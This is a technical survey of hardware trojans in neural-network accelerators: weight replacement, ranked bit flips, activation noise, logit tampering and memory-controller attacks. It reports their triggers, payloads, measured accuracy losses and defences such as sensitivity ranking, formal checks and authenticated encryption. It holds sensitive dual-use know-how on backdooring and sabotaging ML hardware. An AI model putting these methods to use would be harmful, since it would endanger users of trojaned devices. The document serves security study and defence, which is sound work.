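The hardware part consists of a circuit design and a software simulation of its effect. Frman and colleagues estimate that the trojan adds 0.4% to circuit area and 0.3% to power. It fires on a rare combination of signals, which they estimate has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The accuracy figures describe the network while the payload is acting. If the payload affected only one inference in 100,000, average accuracy in use would fall by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. It would fall much further only if the weights stayed altered after the trojan fired.

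### Replacing weights as the chip loads them

An attacker has little control over a weight's new value when zeroing or flipping it, but can choose any value when replacing it. The replacement values have to be stored in the chip. The best-documented example of replacement is the trojan that Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built in *Evil from Within*, which makes a network misread images containing a chosen patch.

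Warnecke and colleagues modified the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design, and ran it on an FPGA. They tested it with VGG-16, an image classifier they had trained on German traffic signs. This kind of accelerator receives weights in portions, without information about which network they belong to, so the trojan stores a short list of memory addresses. When the chip loads data from a listed address, the trojan substitutes its own values before the data reaches on-chip memory. The accelerator then computes as usual, but with the wrong weights.

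The final design replaced 30 weights, which made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles. With a patch covering 6.25% of the image, the network classified a stop sign as a right-of-way sign in 78.15% of cases. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as the clean 8-bit network's. The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the parameters, which matches their share of the last layer's roughly 44,000. VGG-16 as a whole has more than 14 million parameters, so the true share is far smaller.

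Keeping the number of changed weights low was difficult, and the 8-bit format made it harder. One version of the method needed only three changed weights for a somewhat smaller patch, but the new values were so large that they stretched the scale the weights share, and conversion to 8 bits then changed 43,739 stored numbers. Warnecke and colleagues therefore preferred smaller changes to more weights. For the larger patch, seven such changes were enough before conversion, but reaching a 78% success rate on the accelerator took 30. The rate levelled off at 83% after about 40 changes.

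The trojan circuit has no input trigger, because it compares addresses, and those are the same whatever the camera records. In the 2023 version of the paper, Warnecke and colleagues therefore call the trojan always active and independent of external triggers, meaning once somebody has programmed it. The modified network does have an input trigger, the patch, which it detects with its ordinary arithmetic. The 30 new weights make one neuron's response to the patch count towards the wrong class.

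With different values on its list, the replacement circuit could lower accuracy on all images instead of inserting a backdoor, although Warnecke and colleagues did not try this. The attacker could compute those values much less carefully, but would still have to learn where the target network keeps its important weights. Warnecke and colleagues point out that this dependence on position is a weakness. Shuffling the order in which the weights reach the accelerator would stop the trojan from finding the right ones, but would not reveal the circuit.

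### Does ranking beat random choice?

Most of these attacks rely on the claim that corrupting carefully chosen weights does much more damage than corrupting random ones. The evidence goes back to *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), which tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each round of the attack used gradients to estimate which bits would do the most harm if flipped, tried the top candidates from each layer, and kept the most damaging flip. Flipping 13 of the network's 93 million bits lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

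| Experiment | Random choice | Ranked choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues: ResNet-18, 8-bit weights | 100 flips cost less than 1 point | 13 flips cost 69.7 points |
| Galil and colleagues: 48 ImageNet networks, sign flips | Up to 100,000 flips had no consistent effect in many networks | 10 flips cost over 60% of accuracy (relative) in 43 of the 48 |
| Levy and colleagues: VGG on digits, top exponent bit | 1 flip cost nothing, 140 flips cost 61% (relative) | 1 flip cost 82% (relative) |
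| Frman and colleagues: five small tests, zeroing | 9.3 points on average | 26.7 points on average |

Ranking worked best in all four networks, by a wide margin in the large ones. Galil and colleagues ranked weights without using any data. Their simplest method selects the largest weights in the first ten layers, and their best one adds a single run of the network on random noise. Flipping the signs of just two weights removed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18.

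The comparison by Frman and colleagues is the weakest of the four. Zeroing top-ranked weights lowered accuracy more than zeroing random ones in all five of their tests, but for the MLP on Fashion-MNIST the drops were close, at 5.7 and 4.2 points. Their random baseline was also surprisingly harmful. Zeroing seven random weights in the date fruit network lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, whereas 100 random bit flips barely affected ResNet-18. Either their networks were very small or they zeroed whole neurons. Part of ranking's advantage must also come from measuring the damage on the same data they used to choose the weights.

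Network size probably explains some of the variation. *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (2024) describes several versions of a network for a chip that has to work under radiation. Flipping any weight bit made the small, less accurate version worse, but only 6% of the weight bits in the large, more accurate version were sensitive. Ranking helps an attacker most when few bits are sensitive, so it may help only modestly on a network as small as LeNet-5.

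The damage also depends on the number format. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one random floating-point weight could disable ResNet-18, because the weight becomes enormous. Levy and colleagues saw no effect from a single random flip of that bit in their two networks, and very uneven effects from 15 or more flips. Corrupting random floating-point weights therefore has unpredictable effects, which can be severe, whereas 8-bit integers limit how large any weight can become.

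The bit-flip studies look for the fewest flips because they address attacks such as Rowhammer, where every flip takes effort. A trojan on a path that all the weights share can alter every one of them, and the experiments with a few random flips also don't show how much accuracy a network would lose in that case. Ranking allows a trojan to do great damage by changing very little, but it requires access to the weights, which the supplier of a circuit block normally doesn't have.

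A defender usually has the weights and can produce the same ranking. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) built FKeras, a tool that ranks every bit of a network's weights by its sensitivity to faults, so that engineers can protect the sensitive bits and save resources on the rest. Galil and colleagues shielded the weights at the top of their own ranking, then ran the attack of Rakin and colleagues with up to ten bit flips. With about 1% of the weights shielded, the average relative loss of accuracy fell from 88.9% to zero on ResNet-18 and from 93.9% to 1.3% on ResNet-50. The loss on MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, was still 44.3%, although they write that shielding stopped the attack on every model they tried.

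Grimsholm and colleagues also present their ranking as a basis for defence. A follow-up project at Halmstad University, ISLAB/CAISR's *Sensitivity‑Aware Hardening and Run‑Time Detection* (2025), proposes using the ranking to decide where to place monitors and which weights to check for tampering. Where the chip checks a weight also matters, because a check in memory will miss a payload that changes the weight afterwards, on the way to the MAC unit.

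## How do trojans corrupt activations and output scores?

A trojan's payload can leave every stored weight unchanged and instead alter the activations that one layer passes to the next, or the final logits. Checking the weights won't detect this. Activations are also harder to check than weights. A chip can compare its weights with a stored checksum, but it computes new activations for each image and has no stored copy of the correct ones.

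The usual way to describe the corruption is as added noise. If a layer should pass on the activation a, the next layer receives

a′ = a + ε,

where ε is the error. Any change to an activation fits this form. Zeroing it, for instance, makes ε equal to −a. The damage depends on how large ε is and on whether someone chose its sign.

### How an error passes through two layers

The cat-and-dog network can show what happens to ε. Its first layer receives the activations 5, 2 and 3. The first neuron has the weights 4, −6 and 1 and produces 11. Let the second neuron have the weights −1, 3 and 1, so that it produces

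5 × (−1) + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 4,

as in the earlier example. The logits are still 26 for "cat" and 23 for "dog".

Now add an error of 1 to the middle activation, so that the layer receives 5, 3 and 3. Each neuron multiplies the error by its own weight. The first neuron's sum falls by 6 to 5, and the second neuron's rises by 3 to 7. The last layer multiplies these errors by its weights in turn:

cat: 2 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 17

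dog: 1 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 26

"Cat" was ahead by 3, and now "dog" is ahead by 9. A corrupted activation changes the sum of every neuron that uses it, but only for the current image, whereas a corrupted weight in this layer would have changed only one neuron's sum.

ReLU can stop an error. If a neuron's correct sum is −10 and the error adds 6, the sum becomes −4, and ReLU outputs 0 with or without the error. If the correct sum is −2, the same error produces an activation of 4 instead of 0. ReLU also limits how far an error can lower an activation. In the example, an error of 2 in the middle activation lowers the first neuron's sum to −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and a larger error can't lower that neuron's output further. ReLU doesn't limit how far an error can raise an activation, so a payload that adds large positive numbers can do more harm than one that erases values.

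### Why random errors partly cancel

Suppose that each of the three incoming activations is off by 0.2, either up or down. As long as both sums stay positive, the lead of "cat" over "dog" is

3 + 6ε₁ − 12ε₂ − ε₃.

The factors 6, −12 and −1 come from multiplying the weights of the two layers together. Only two of the eight combinations of signs make the lead negative, so a circuit that picked the signs at random would change the prediction a quarter of the time. An attacker who knew the weights would pick −0.2, +0.2 and +0.2, which changes the lead to 3 − 1.2 − 2.4 − 0.2 = −0.8 every time.

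Real layers are much wider, and the advantage of choosing the signs grows with the width. When n errors of size s are multiplied by weights of size w, they add up to nsw if every error has the most harmful sign. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about √n × sw. With 10,000 activations, the random total is about a hundred times smaller.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for whole classifiers. They compared the smallest change that alters an image's label with the distance one has to go in a random direction to alter it. For an image made up of d numbers, the random change has to be about √d times as large, provided that the boundary between the classes isn't too sharply curved. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the factor is about 388. Their experiments on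 trained networks matched the estimates closely. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a linear classifier with d = 2,500, for which random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as chosen noise. (The rule of thumb gives 50.)

Both results are about noise in the image. But the later layers of a network form a classifier that takes a feature map as input, so the argument should also apply to noise in activations wherever the decision boundaries are smooth enough.

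Even partial control over the noise greatly reduces how large it needs to be. Fawzi and colleagues found that an attacker who can choose the noise freely within m random directions out of d needs noise √(d/m) times as large as the ideal pattern. With control over 1% of the directions, the noise needs to be 10 times as large, compared with 388 times for the colour image above with no control.

In *Vulnerability analysis on noise-injection based hardware attack on deep neural networks*, Liu, Wang and Chang (2020) injected noise into each layer of ten well-known image classifiers. In the older AlexNet and VGG networks, the last convolutional layer was the most vulnerable. In more than 65% of the computing layers in the newer Inception, ResNet and DenseNet families, disturbing 0.1% of the values, or one value per channel, could overturn the original prediction. The more accurate networks were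 more easily disturbed at certain layers.

This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier result for the digit classifier LeNet, where a trojan had to erase 29% of the first layer's values to lower accuracy by 10%. Erasing a value causes an error no larger than the value itself, while injected noise can cause a much larger one. Also, a payload that can overturn a prediction doesn't necessarily do so on most images.

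*Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds noise to a network's features during training so that the network better tolerates errors from ageing transistors. This should also help against a trojan that injects random errors of a similar size, but it is less clear that it would help against errors an attacker chose for their effect.

### One pattern for every image

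The most harmful noise is different for each image, and calculating it takes the network's weights and a lot of computation, so a trojan could hardly do it on the chip. An attacker can instead use a universal adversarial perturbation, a single noise pattern, prepared in advance, that changes a network's answer on most images. Patterns prepared with one network often work on others, so this attack, unlike the weight-ranking attacks, doesn't need the target network's weights.

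In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021) proposed adding a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that changes a network's label for many different images, inside the accelerator. They limited the size of one such pattern to 5% of the images' maximum and added it to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The label changed on 90.8% of the images with AlexNet, 88.9% with VGG-16, 85.3% with GoogLeNet and 84.2% with ResNet-50.

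These percentages are fooling rates, which count every changed label, including labels that were wrong to begin with, so they don't measure the drop in accuracy. Sadi and colleagues plotted accuracy only relative to the clean network's and gave no percentages for it, but the fooling rates allow a rough estimate. ResNet-50 kept its label on 15.8% of the images. Any correct answer under attack was either among these or a wrong answer that the noise happened to correct, which should be rare with 1,000 classes. Accuracy was therefore probably no higher than about 16% on ResNet-50 and about 9% on AlexNet.

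Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only slightly. To do comparable damage, Sadi and colleagues needed random noise with at least half the image's magnitude, about ten times as large as the chosen pattern. This ratio is far below the factor of 388, as expected, because that factor applies to the best pattern for one particular image. A universal pattern has to be larger because it must work on nearly all images.

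The design relies on filtering being linear, which means that filtering an image plus noise gives the same result as filtering each separately and adding the results. Suppose a filter has the weights 1 and −2, two pixels have the values 10 and 4, and the noise is 1 and −1. Adding the noise first gives 11 × 1 + 3 × (−2) = 5. Filtering separately gives 2 for the pixels and 3 for the noise, which also add up to 5. The MAC array can therefore add the noise while computing the first layer, without altering the pixels beforehand. Every later layer runs as usual on the corrupted feature map. A check for tampering in the camera's image finds nothing because the image is still clean.

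Sadi and colleagues assume that malware or a trojan starts the attack. Once started, it would affect every image without needing an input trigger. In their experiment, a script with administrator rights altered the compiled program on a simulated chip with an open-source processor and a MAC array. They calculated the fooling rates separately, in ordinary machine learning software. They demonstrated the arithmetic and the effect of the noise, but they did not build a trojan circuit or show how large one would be.

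The attack would also leave traces, because its pattern takes up about 74 kilobytes of memory and the first layer needs up to twice as many multiplications. Sadi and colleagues argue that the extra work wouldn't stand out, since many accelerators skip multiplications by zero and the number of operations already varies from image to image. But a tester could still detect it by running the *same* image on a clean chip and comparing the number of operations in the first layer, which should be identical if the tested chip is also clean.

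The evidence also doesn't fully support the claim that the attack needs almost no knowledge of the network. All four networks classify ImageNet photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern would work on a network trained on traffic signs or X-rays. A supplier who sells circuit blocks to many customers may not know which kind of network the chip will run.

Since these two studies of noise, researchers have mostly corrupted activations in other ways. Odetola and Hasan (2021) put a trojan into the arithmetic of individual layers, assuming a contractor who sees neither the first nor the last layers of the network. The trojan fires at random instead of at regular intervals, and the error spreads through all later layers. The memory-controller trojan that Lee and colleagues cite modifies activations on their way to off-chip memory. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering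 Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, combined physical faults in feature maps with a weakness in the model, so their attack needs no trojan in the chip.

### Changing the scores themselves

Later layers can mask an error in an early layer before it changes a prediction, whereas an error in the logits directly affects the final comparison. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) showed that this last step is vulnerable: they changed the predicted class of a network on an FPGA by disturbing the clock once.

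In *FINN-Tro*, published in September 2026, Ahmed and colleagues built a trojan for the same part of the network. A compromised compiler adds logic to the last layer's circuit. This logic collects all the logits, changes them if the trigger has fired, and passes them on to the comparison.

The three payloads raise one class's logit, lower one class's logit, or swap the logits of two classes. If the logits are 26 for "cat" and 23 for "dog", the prediction changes to "dog" whether the trojan raises the "dog" logit by 10 to 33, lowers the "cat" logit by 10 to 16, or swaps the two. The payloads all have the same effect when there are only two classes, but their effects differ a lot when there are ten.

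The trigger counts inferences. The payload acts either on every Nth inference (periodic mode) or on every inference from the Nth onward (persistent mode). Ahmed and colleagues set N to 5 and raised or lowered the logit of class 3 by 255. They built one clean accelerator and six trojaned ones for each of two networks, a small fully connected network for MNIST digits and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and ran them on a PYNQ-Z1 FPGA board.

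| Payload | Acts on | MNIST accuracy | MNIST, extra LUTs | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10, extra LUTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | 92.96% | – | 84.19% | – |
| Raise class 3 | Every 5th image | 76.20% | 892 | 69.80% | 211 |
| Raise class 3 | All from the 5th on | 10.12% | 896 | 10.00% | 635 |
| Swap two classes | Every 5th image | 89.67% | 853 | 81.38% | 224 |
| Swap two classes | All from the 5th on | 74.74% | 850 | 68.97% | 248 |
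| Lower class 3 | Every 5th image | 91.43% | 915 | 83.29% | 236 |
| Lower class 3 | All from the 5th on | 84.33% | 922 | 78.84% | 246 |

The persistent results follow almost entirely from how common each class is. If the trojan forces every answer to be class 3, the network is correct only on images of class 3. These make up 10.1% of the MNIST test images and exactly 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones, very close to the measured accuracies of 10.12% and 10.00%. Swapping two classes mainly affects images of those classes, about a fifth of the total, and lowered accuracy by 18.2 points on MNIST and 15.2 on CIFAR-10. Lowering one class mainly affects a tenth of the images and lowered accuracy by 8.6 and 5.4 points. The losses on CIFAR-10 are smaller partly because the clean network already got more of these images wrong.

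An attacker who changes logits can choose the size of the accuracy drop without seeing the weights, which other attackers cannot do. The attacker only needs to know roughly how often each class occurs.

The trojan increased the number of LUTs by up to 6.7% on MNIST and 2.5% on CIFAR-10, and the number of flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) by up to 7.5% and 4.0%. It is considerably larger than the drift trojans of Grimsholm and colleagues, which needed at most 136 LUTs, probably because it has to store and rebuild all the logits. The same payload took fewer LUTs in the larger network, and one CIFAR-10 build needed more than twice as many as the other five, so some of the variation must come from how the design software optimized each build.

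The trojan reduced speed by up to 3.5% on MNIST, from 737,655 to 711,864 images per second, and by up to 1.5% on CIFAR-10. Power changed by at most 11 milliwatts, and ten of the twelve trojaned builds used slightly less power than the clean one. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the trojan would be hard to notice by measuring resources and power. The power figures support this, but the LUT figures support it only if the owner can't compile the same network with a trusted copy of FINN for comparison.

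A trojan could also alter outputs other than class scores. Ahmed and colleagues cite ShrinkBox, an attack on object detectors that changes the boxes drawn around objects when a specific trigger is present. The altered boxes cause a driver-assistance system to misjudge distances and warn the driver late or not at all.

### Firing on every Nth image

As with FeSHI, the average drop is the share of images affected times the accuracy lost on them. For a trojan that fires periodically, that share is 1/N. Let A₀ be the clean accuracy and A₁ the accuracy when the payload acts on every image. If the affected images are typical of the rest, the average accuracy is A₀ − (A₀ − A₁)/N, or

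A = (1 − 1/N)A₀ + (1/N)A₁.

*FINN-Tro* makes it possible to test this, because the persistent mode measures A₁ almost directly. (Only the first four images escape the payload.) For the payload that raises class 3 on MNIST, with N = 5, the formula gives

0.8 × 92.96% + 0.2 × 10.12% = 76.39%.

Ahmed and colleagues measured 76.20%. The other five pairs agree about as well:

| Payload, every 5th image | Data | Predicted | Measured |
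|---|---|---|---|
| Raise class 3 | MNIST | 76.39% | 76.20% |
| Raise class 3 | CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 69.80% |
| Swap two classes | MNIST | 89.32% | 89.67% |
| Swap two classes | CIFAR-10 | 81.15% | 81.38% |
| Lower class 3 | MNIST | 91.23% | 91.43% |
| Lower class 3 | CIFAR-10 | 83.12% | 83.29% |

The largest difference is 0.45 points. Small differences are normal, because the payload affects one particular fifth of the test images, and that fifth may be slightly easier or harder than the rest.

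By the same formula, a payload that lowers accuracy by 82.84 points when it acts on every image lowers it by 16.6 points at N = 5 and by less than 0.1 points at N = 1,000.

The formula can be misleading if the order of the images has a pattern. For example, a car might send images from five cameras to the accelerator in turn. A trojan that fires on every fifth inference would affect the same camera each time. The average might still be close to the formula's prediction, but all the additional errors would be in one direction of view, which is much more dangerous than the same number of errors spread around the car.

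### Why a one-image check misses a counter

FINN can check an accelerator design at selected build steps by running an input through it and comparing the output with a golden reference. The comparison is exact, so it should catch a payload that adds 255 to a logit. But the check uses only one input and resets the design's state every time.

With N = 5, the trojan's counter starts at zero, counts one inference and returns to zero at the next reset, so the payload never acts during a check. Repeating the check doesn't activate the payload, even with a different image each time, because each check starts the counter at zero.

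A better check would run many images in a row without a reset and compare every logit with the software model's. Five images would be enough to expose all six versions of this trojan. Comparing only the predicted classes could miss it, because raising the score of class 3 doesn't change the answer for an image already classified as class 3.

However, the tester doesn't know N, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a larger one. A run of n images can only rule out counters that fire within n inferences. That guarantee is still useful on the finished board, where the MNIST accelerator processes about 2.7 billion images an hour and the CIFAR-10 accelerator about 7 million. Simulating the circuit is far slower, so testing the same number of images would take much too long.

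Formal verification avoids the wait by using mathematical proof to check whether a circuit can ever break a stated rule, instead of trying inputs one at a time. *hardware trojan design and detection with formal verification to deep neural network* uses it to find trojans that random simulation had missed in a digit-recognition circuit. For an ordinary image classifier, a suitable rule would be that the same image must always produce the same logits, however many images came before it. Any counter that can affect the output breaks this rule, whatever the value of N.

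The owner could also measure accuracy on the board and compare it with the software model's on the same images. The mildest version of the trojan lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.90 percentage points, or about 90 images in a test set of 10,000. Chance can't explain even that small a drop, because the chip and the model should perform the same integer arithmetic and agree on every image. *FINN-Tro* therefore demonstrates a gap in the compiler's built-in check, but an owner who tested the finished accelerator with some care would detect the trojan at N = 5.

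### Lowering confidence without changing the answer

Some payloads would pass even that accuracy test, because they leave every prediction as it was. Many systems use the logits for more than picking a class. They also convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. With the logits 26 and 23, the probability of "cat" is

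e²⁶ / (e²⁶ + e²³) ≈ 0.95.

If a payload halves both logits, they become 13 and 11.5. "Cat" is still ahead, but its probability falls to about 0.82. Dividing them by 8 lowers it to 0.59. (Adding the same number to both logits would change nothing, since softmax depends only on the differences between them.)

Whether this matters depends on how the system uses the probability. A medical device might refer a case to a doctor whenever its confidence is below 90%. The payload that halves the logits would make it also refer cases like the cat-and-dog example, where the network's answer was right. With enough such cases the device would be little use, even though its measured accuracy hadn't changed. A chip that reports only the winning class, like the FINN accelerators, is immune to this attack.

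The 2022 conference paper *Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks*, by Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini, presents eight trojans. Some lower the network's confidence, and others cause wrong answers. The attacker doesn't need the model or control over the design tools. On MNIST, the trojans achieved all their goals 100% of the time. On average, they increased resource use by about 0.2%, delay by 2% and dynamic power (the power a circuit uses when its signals switch) by 3%.

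The paper's abstract doesn't specify a trigger for any of the eight, so it's unclear which need a particular input and which would act on every image. The perfect success rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because a payload that can overwrite a network's outputs will nearly always produce the result it was built for. For example, the persistent payload in *FINN-Tro* forced every answer to be class 3.

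Grailoo and colleagues applied a reverse engineering technique to the trojaned circuits and found that some of the payloads hardly changed the structure of the netlist, the list of a circuit's gates and connections, so somebody inspecting the circuit might overlook them. An exact comparison of the logits would still reveal a confidence-lowering payload as soon as it acted.

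## How do trojans attack data in off-chip memory?

An accelerator keeps weights and feature maps in off-chip memory because its on-chip memory is too small to hold them. Zhao, Hu and colleagues, in *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), put typical on-chip memory at 100 to 300 kilobytes. Even at one byte per number, that is too small for the about 138 million weights in the ImageNet version of VGG-16, or for the 3.2 million activations that its first layer alone produces from an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

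Weights and large feature maps stored in off-chip memory pass through the memory controller, where a trojan can corrupt them without being connected to the arithmetic circuits.

### What the memory traffic reveals

For every request, the controller handles an address, the data, and a signal that distinguishes reads from writes. A trojan can also record the order of the requests and how much data each transfer moves. In an invented example, a network with three layers might produce this traffic:

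| Layer | Addresses read | Addresses written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–99 and 1000–1049 | 5000–5199 |
| 2 | 5000–5199 and 1050–1149 | 6000–6099 |
| 3 | 6000–6099 and 1150–1199 | 7000–7009 |

The accelerator writes to addresses 5000–5199 and then reads them back. During inference only feature maps produce this pattern, so these addresses hold a feature map, and a new layer begins when the reading starts. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) uses the same rule. The accelerator reads addresses 1000–1199 but never writes to them, and their contents are the same in every inference, so they hold weights. Addresses 0–99 hold a different image in each inference. The last layer writes only ten numbers, which suggests ten classes.

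Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe an attack that works out the shape of each layer from these sizes. In a convolutional layer,

output width = (input width − filter width + 2 × padding) / stride + 1,

where padding is the border added on each side and stride is how far the filter moves at each step. If a layer turns a 32-wide feature map into a 28-wide one with no padding and a stride of 1, the filter must be 5 wide. Several combinations may fit, so the attacker also measures how long each layer takes and rules out those that would need too much or too little arithmetic. The attack works even if the data is encrypted, because the addresses are not.

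*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) points out that a reconfigurable accelerator pauses before each layer to set up new connections, and these pauses also mark the boundaries between layers.

A trojan that only needs to know when an inference ends can use a simpler measure, the number of reads per write. The last layer of VGG-16 turns 4,096 activations into 1,000 logits. If each number crosses the bus once, the layer reads about 4.1 million numbers, nearly all of them weights, and writes 1,000, or about 4,100 reads per write. The first layer of the next inference reads about 152,000 numbers and writes 3.2 million, or about 0.05 reads per write. A drop this large shows that a new image is arriving, regardless of the weights' values.

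### The Memory Trojan experiments

Zhao and colleagues used this drop in their Memory Trojan, the memory-controller design that Lee and colleagues cite in their survey. They assume an attacker who supplies the memory controller and has no access to the model, the design tools or the rest of the chip. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extended this work with simulations of three accelerator designs running several families of image classifiers. The last layer was easy to distinguish on all three designs.

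Both papers describe an input-triggered trojan. After locating the image in the memory traffic, the trojan checks it for a fractal, a geometric pattern that repeats itself at smaller scales. Each memory request contains only a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, so the circuit compares patches and activates if enough of them are alike. On 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, the simpler version activated by mistake on about 0.02% (roughly 250 images), and a version with twice the detection hardware had no false activations. Under the heaviest combination of cropping, rotation and blurring, the trigger detected 91% of the fractal images.

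When the trojan fires, the payload sets randomly chosen activations to 0 on their way to DRAM, so 11, 4, 7 and 2 might become 11, 0, 7 and 2. Zhao and colleagues chose zeros because the controller has very little time to alter data during a write, and clearing a value is easier than replacing it with a particular one. The stored weights stay intact because the accelerator never writes weights during inference. In the 2020 design, the payload stays active for a fixed period after the trojan fires, so it would also corrupt the activations of ordinary images that arrive in that time.

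Both papers plot accuracy after the attack relative to the clean network's, not as a plain percentage. When Hu and colleagues zeroed 30% of the values in the convolutional layers of ResNet-34, the network lost 95% of its accuracy. They give the clean accuracy of the ResNet family as about 73%, so ResNet-34 would have labelled about 4% of images correctly, a drop of roughly 69 points.

Erasing a similar share of values did far less damage to the digit classifier LeNet in experiments by Odetola and colleagues. But they corrupted only one layer, while Zhao and colleagues describe injecting errors into every convolutional layer. ResNet-34 has more than thirty of these layers, and it has to choose among 1,000 classes, while LeNet chooses among ten.

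In the fully connected layers near the output, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of values zeroed. Hu and colleagues conclude that an attacker could use these layers to set the accuracy drop precisely. But they also say that an accelerator sends results to DRAM only when its on-chip memory is full. A fully connected layer in VGG-16 outputs at most 4,096 values, or about 4 kilobytes at one byte each, which may never leave the chip. They zeroed the values in PyTorch, a software library for running networks, which doesn't model that limit. The smaller feature maps in the late convolutional layers may also stay on the chip.

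The circuit is tiny. In a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, it takes up about 807 square micrometres, 0.09% of the area of a memory controller and about 0.00024% of an accelerator the size of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit:

| Part of the trojan | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|
| Locating the image in the traffic | 170 |
| Recognizing the fractal | 610 |
| Zeroing activations | 26 |

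The 2020 paper adds a second payload, which pastes a small prepared patch into the image to make the network give a specific wrong answer. This version is larger, at about 2,161 square micrometres.

### Would it work without the image trigger?

The zeroing payload doesn't depend on the trigger, so a counter could activate it, or it could always be on. It only has to detect that the accelerator is writing, because nearly everything an accelerator writes during inference is feature-map data. Based on the areas above, leaving out the image circuits would shrink the trojan by about 97%.

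Neither paper tested a version without the image trigger, so it is an inference that the circuit would work without one. Hu and colleagues mention triggers based on events in the circuit, but they preferred an image because it gives the attacker more precise control. They evaluated the trigger and payload separately in software and used the circuit design only to estimate area and power, so even the complete image-triggered trojan did not run on a chip. The accuracy figures still apply without the image trigger, because they describe a network whose feature maps the payload is corrupting, regardless of what activated it.

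One weakness of the inference is that a memory controller may also carry the weights when the owner loads a model, and perhaps program instructions. A payload that zeroed every kind of write could therefore crash the device instead of making it less accurate. An always-on payload that removed 95% of a network's accuracy would also make the network fail its first accuracy test.

### Tampering on the bus or in the DRAM

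An attacker can also corrupt the data after it has left the chip. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who connect a probe to the bus between the accelerator and the DRAM, and others who flip stored bits with lasers, electromagnetic pulses or Rowhammer. In practice, these attacks differ from a trojan in several ways:

| | Trojan in the memory controller | Tampering on the bus | Faults in the DRAM |
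|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before the chip is sold | While it is in use | While it is in use |
| Access needed | The design of one circuit block | The circuit board | The memory, or a program running nearby |
| Devices affected | Every chip with that block | One | One at a time |
| How the owner can end it | Replace the chip | Remove the probe | Stop the attack and reload the data |

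Feature maps are a poor target for Rowhammer because they may stay in DRAM for only a few milliseconds, while an attack cited by Lee and colleagues took up to 100 seconds to flip about 20 bits. Weights stay in DRAM for as long as the network is loaded. A trojan in the controller isn't limited by how long data stays in DRAM, because it can alter each value as it passes.

### Encryption, tags and version numbers

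The main defence for off-chip data is authenticated encryption, which encrypts the data and checks it for tampering. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form. An encryption engine on the chip feeds a secret key, the data's address and a version number into AES, a standard cipher, to produce a string of random-looking bits called the pad. The engine encrypts the data by XORing it with the pad, and decrypts it by applying the same pad again.

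Suppose that an activation is 11 and that the pad for it is 01100110:

00001011 XOR 01100110 = 01101101.

The DRAM stores 01101101, which reveals nothing about the activation without the key. But encryption alone doesn't prevent damage. If a payload sets the stored bits to 0, the engine decrypts them to 01100110, which is 102. The network then receives an arbitrary number instead of a zero, which may well be worse. If the payload flips the top stored bit, the top bit of the activation flips too, and 11 becomes −117.

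The engine therefore also computes a tag, a short code that depends on the data and a secret key. (Engineers often call this tag a MAC, for "message authentication code", which is unrelated to MAC units.) When the chip reads the data back, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who changes the data can't produce the matching tag without the key.

An attacker could still replay old data by saving a block of one image's feature map with its valid tag, then returning both when the chip reads the same block for the next image. The version number prevents this because it goes up with every write and the tag depends on it. If the chip last wrote version 8 of a block and the attacker returns version 7, the tags don't match.

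This method protects feature maps as well as weights, unlike a checksum prepared in advance, because the engine makes a new tag each time the chip writes to memory.

### What the protection costs

Tags take up memory and have to be transferred with the data. An ordinary processor also has to store its version numbers in DRAM and protect them with further tags, because it can't predict which addresses a program will use. An accelerator follows a fixed schedule, so it can compute the version numbers instead of storing them.

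Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 networks on two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first Tensor Processing Unit and one on a Samsung phone chip. They compared their own design with MGX, which computes version numbers on the chip, and with a scheme based on SGX, Intel's protection for ordinary processors. The other two schemes used one tag for every 64 bytes.

| Scheme | Server chip: extra traffic | Server chip: slowdown | Phone chip: extra traffic | Phone chip: slowdown |
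|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on SGX | 30% | 22.04% | 28.29% | 21.10% |
| MGX | 12.51% | 10.93% | 12.63% | 10.95% |
| Xuan and colleagues | 0.12% | Negligible | 0.03% | Negligible |

With one tag for every 512 bytes, the slowdown under MGX fell to 4.28% on the server chip and 2.90% on the phone chip. Xuan and colleagues' design saves more by merging all of a layer's tags into one.

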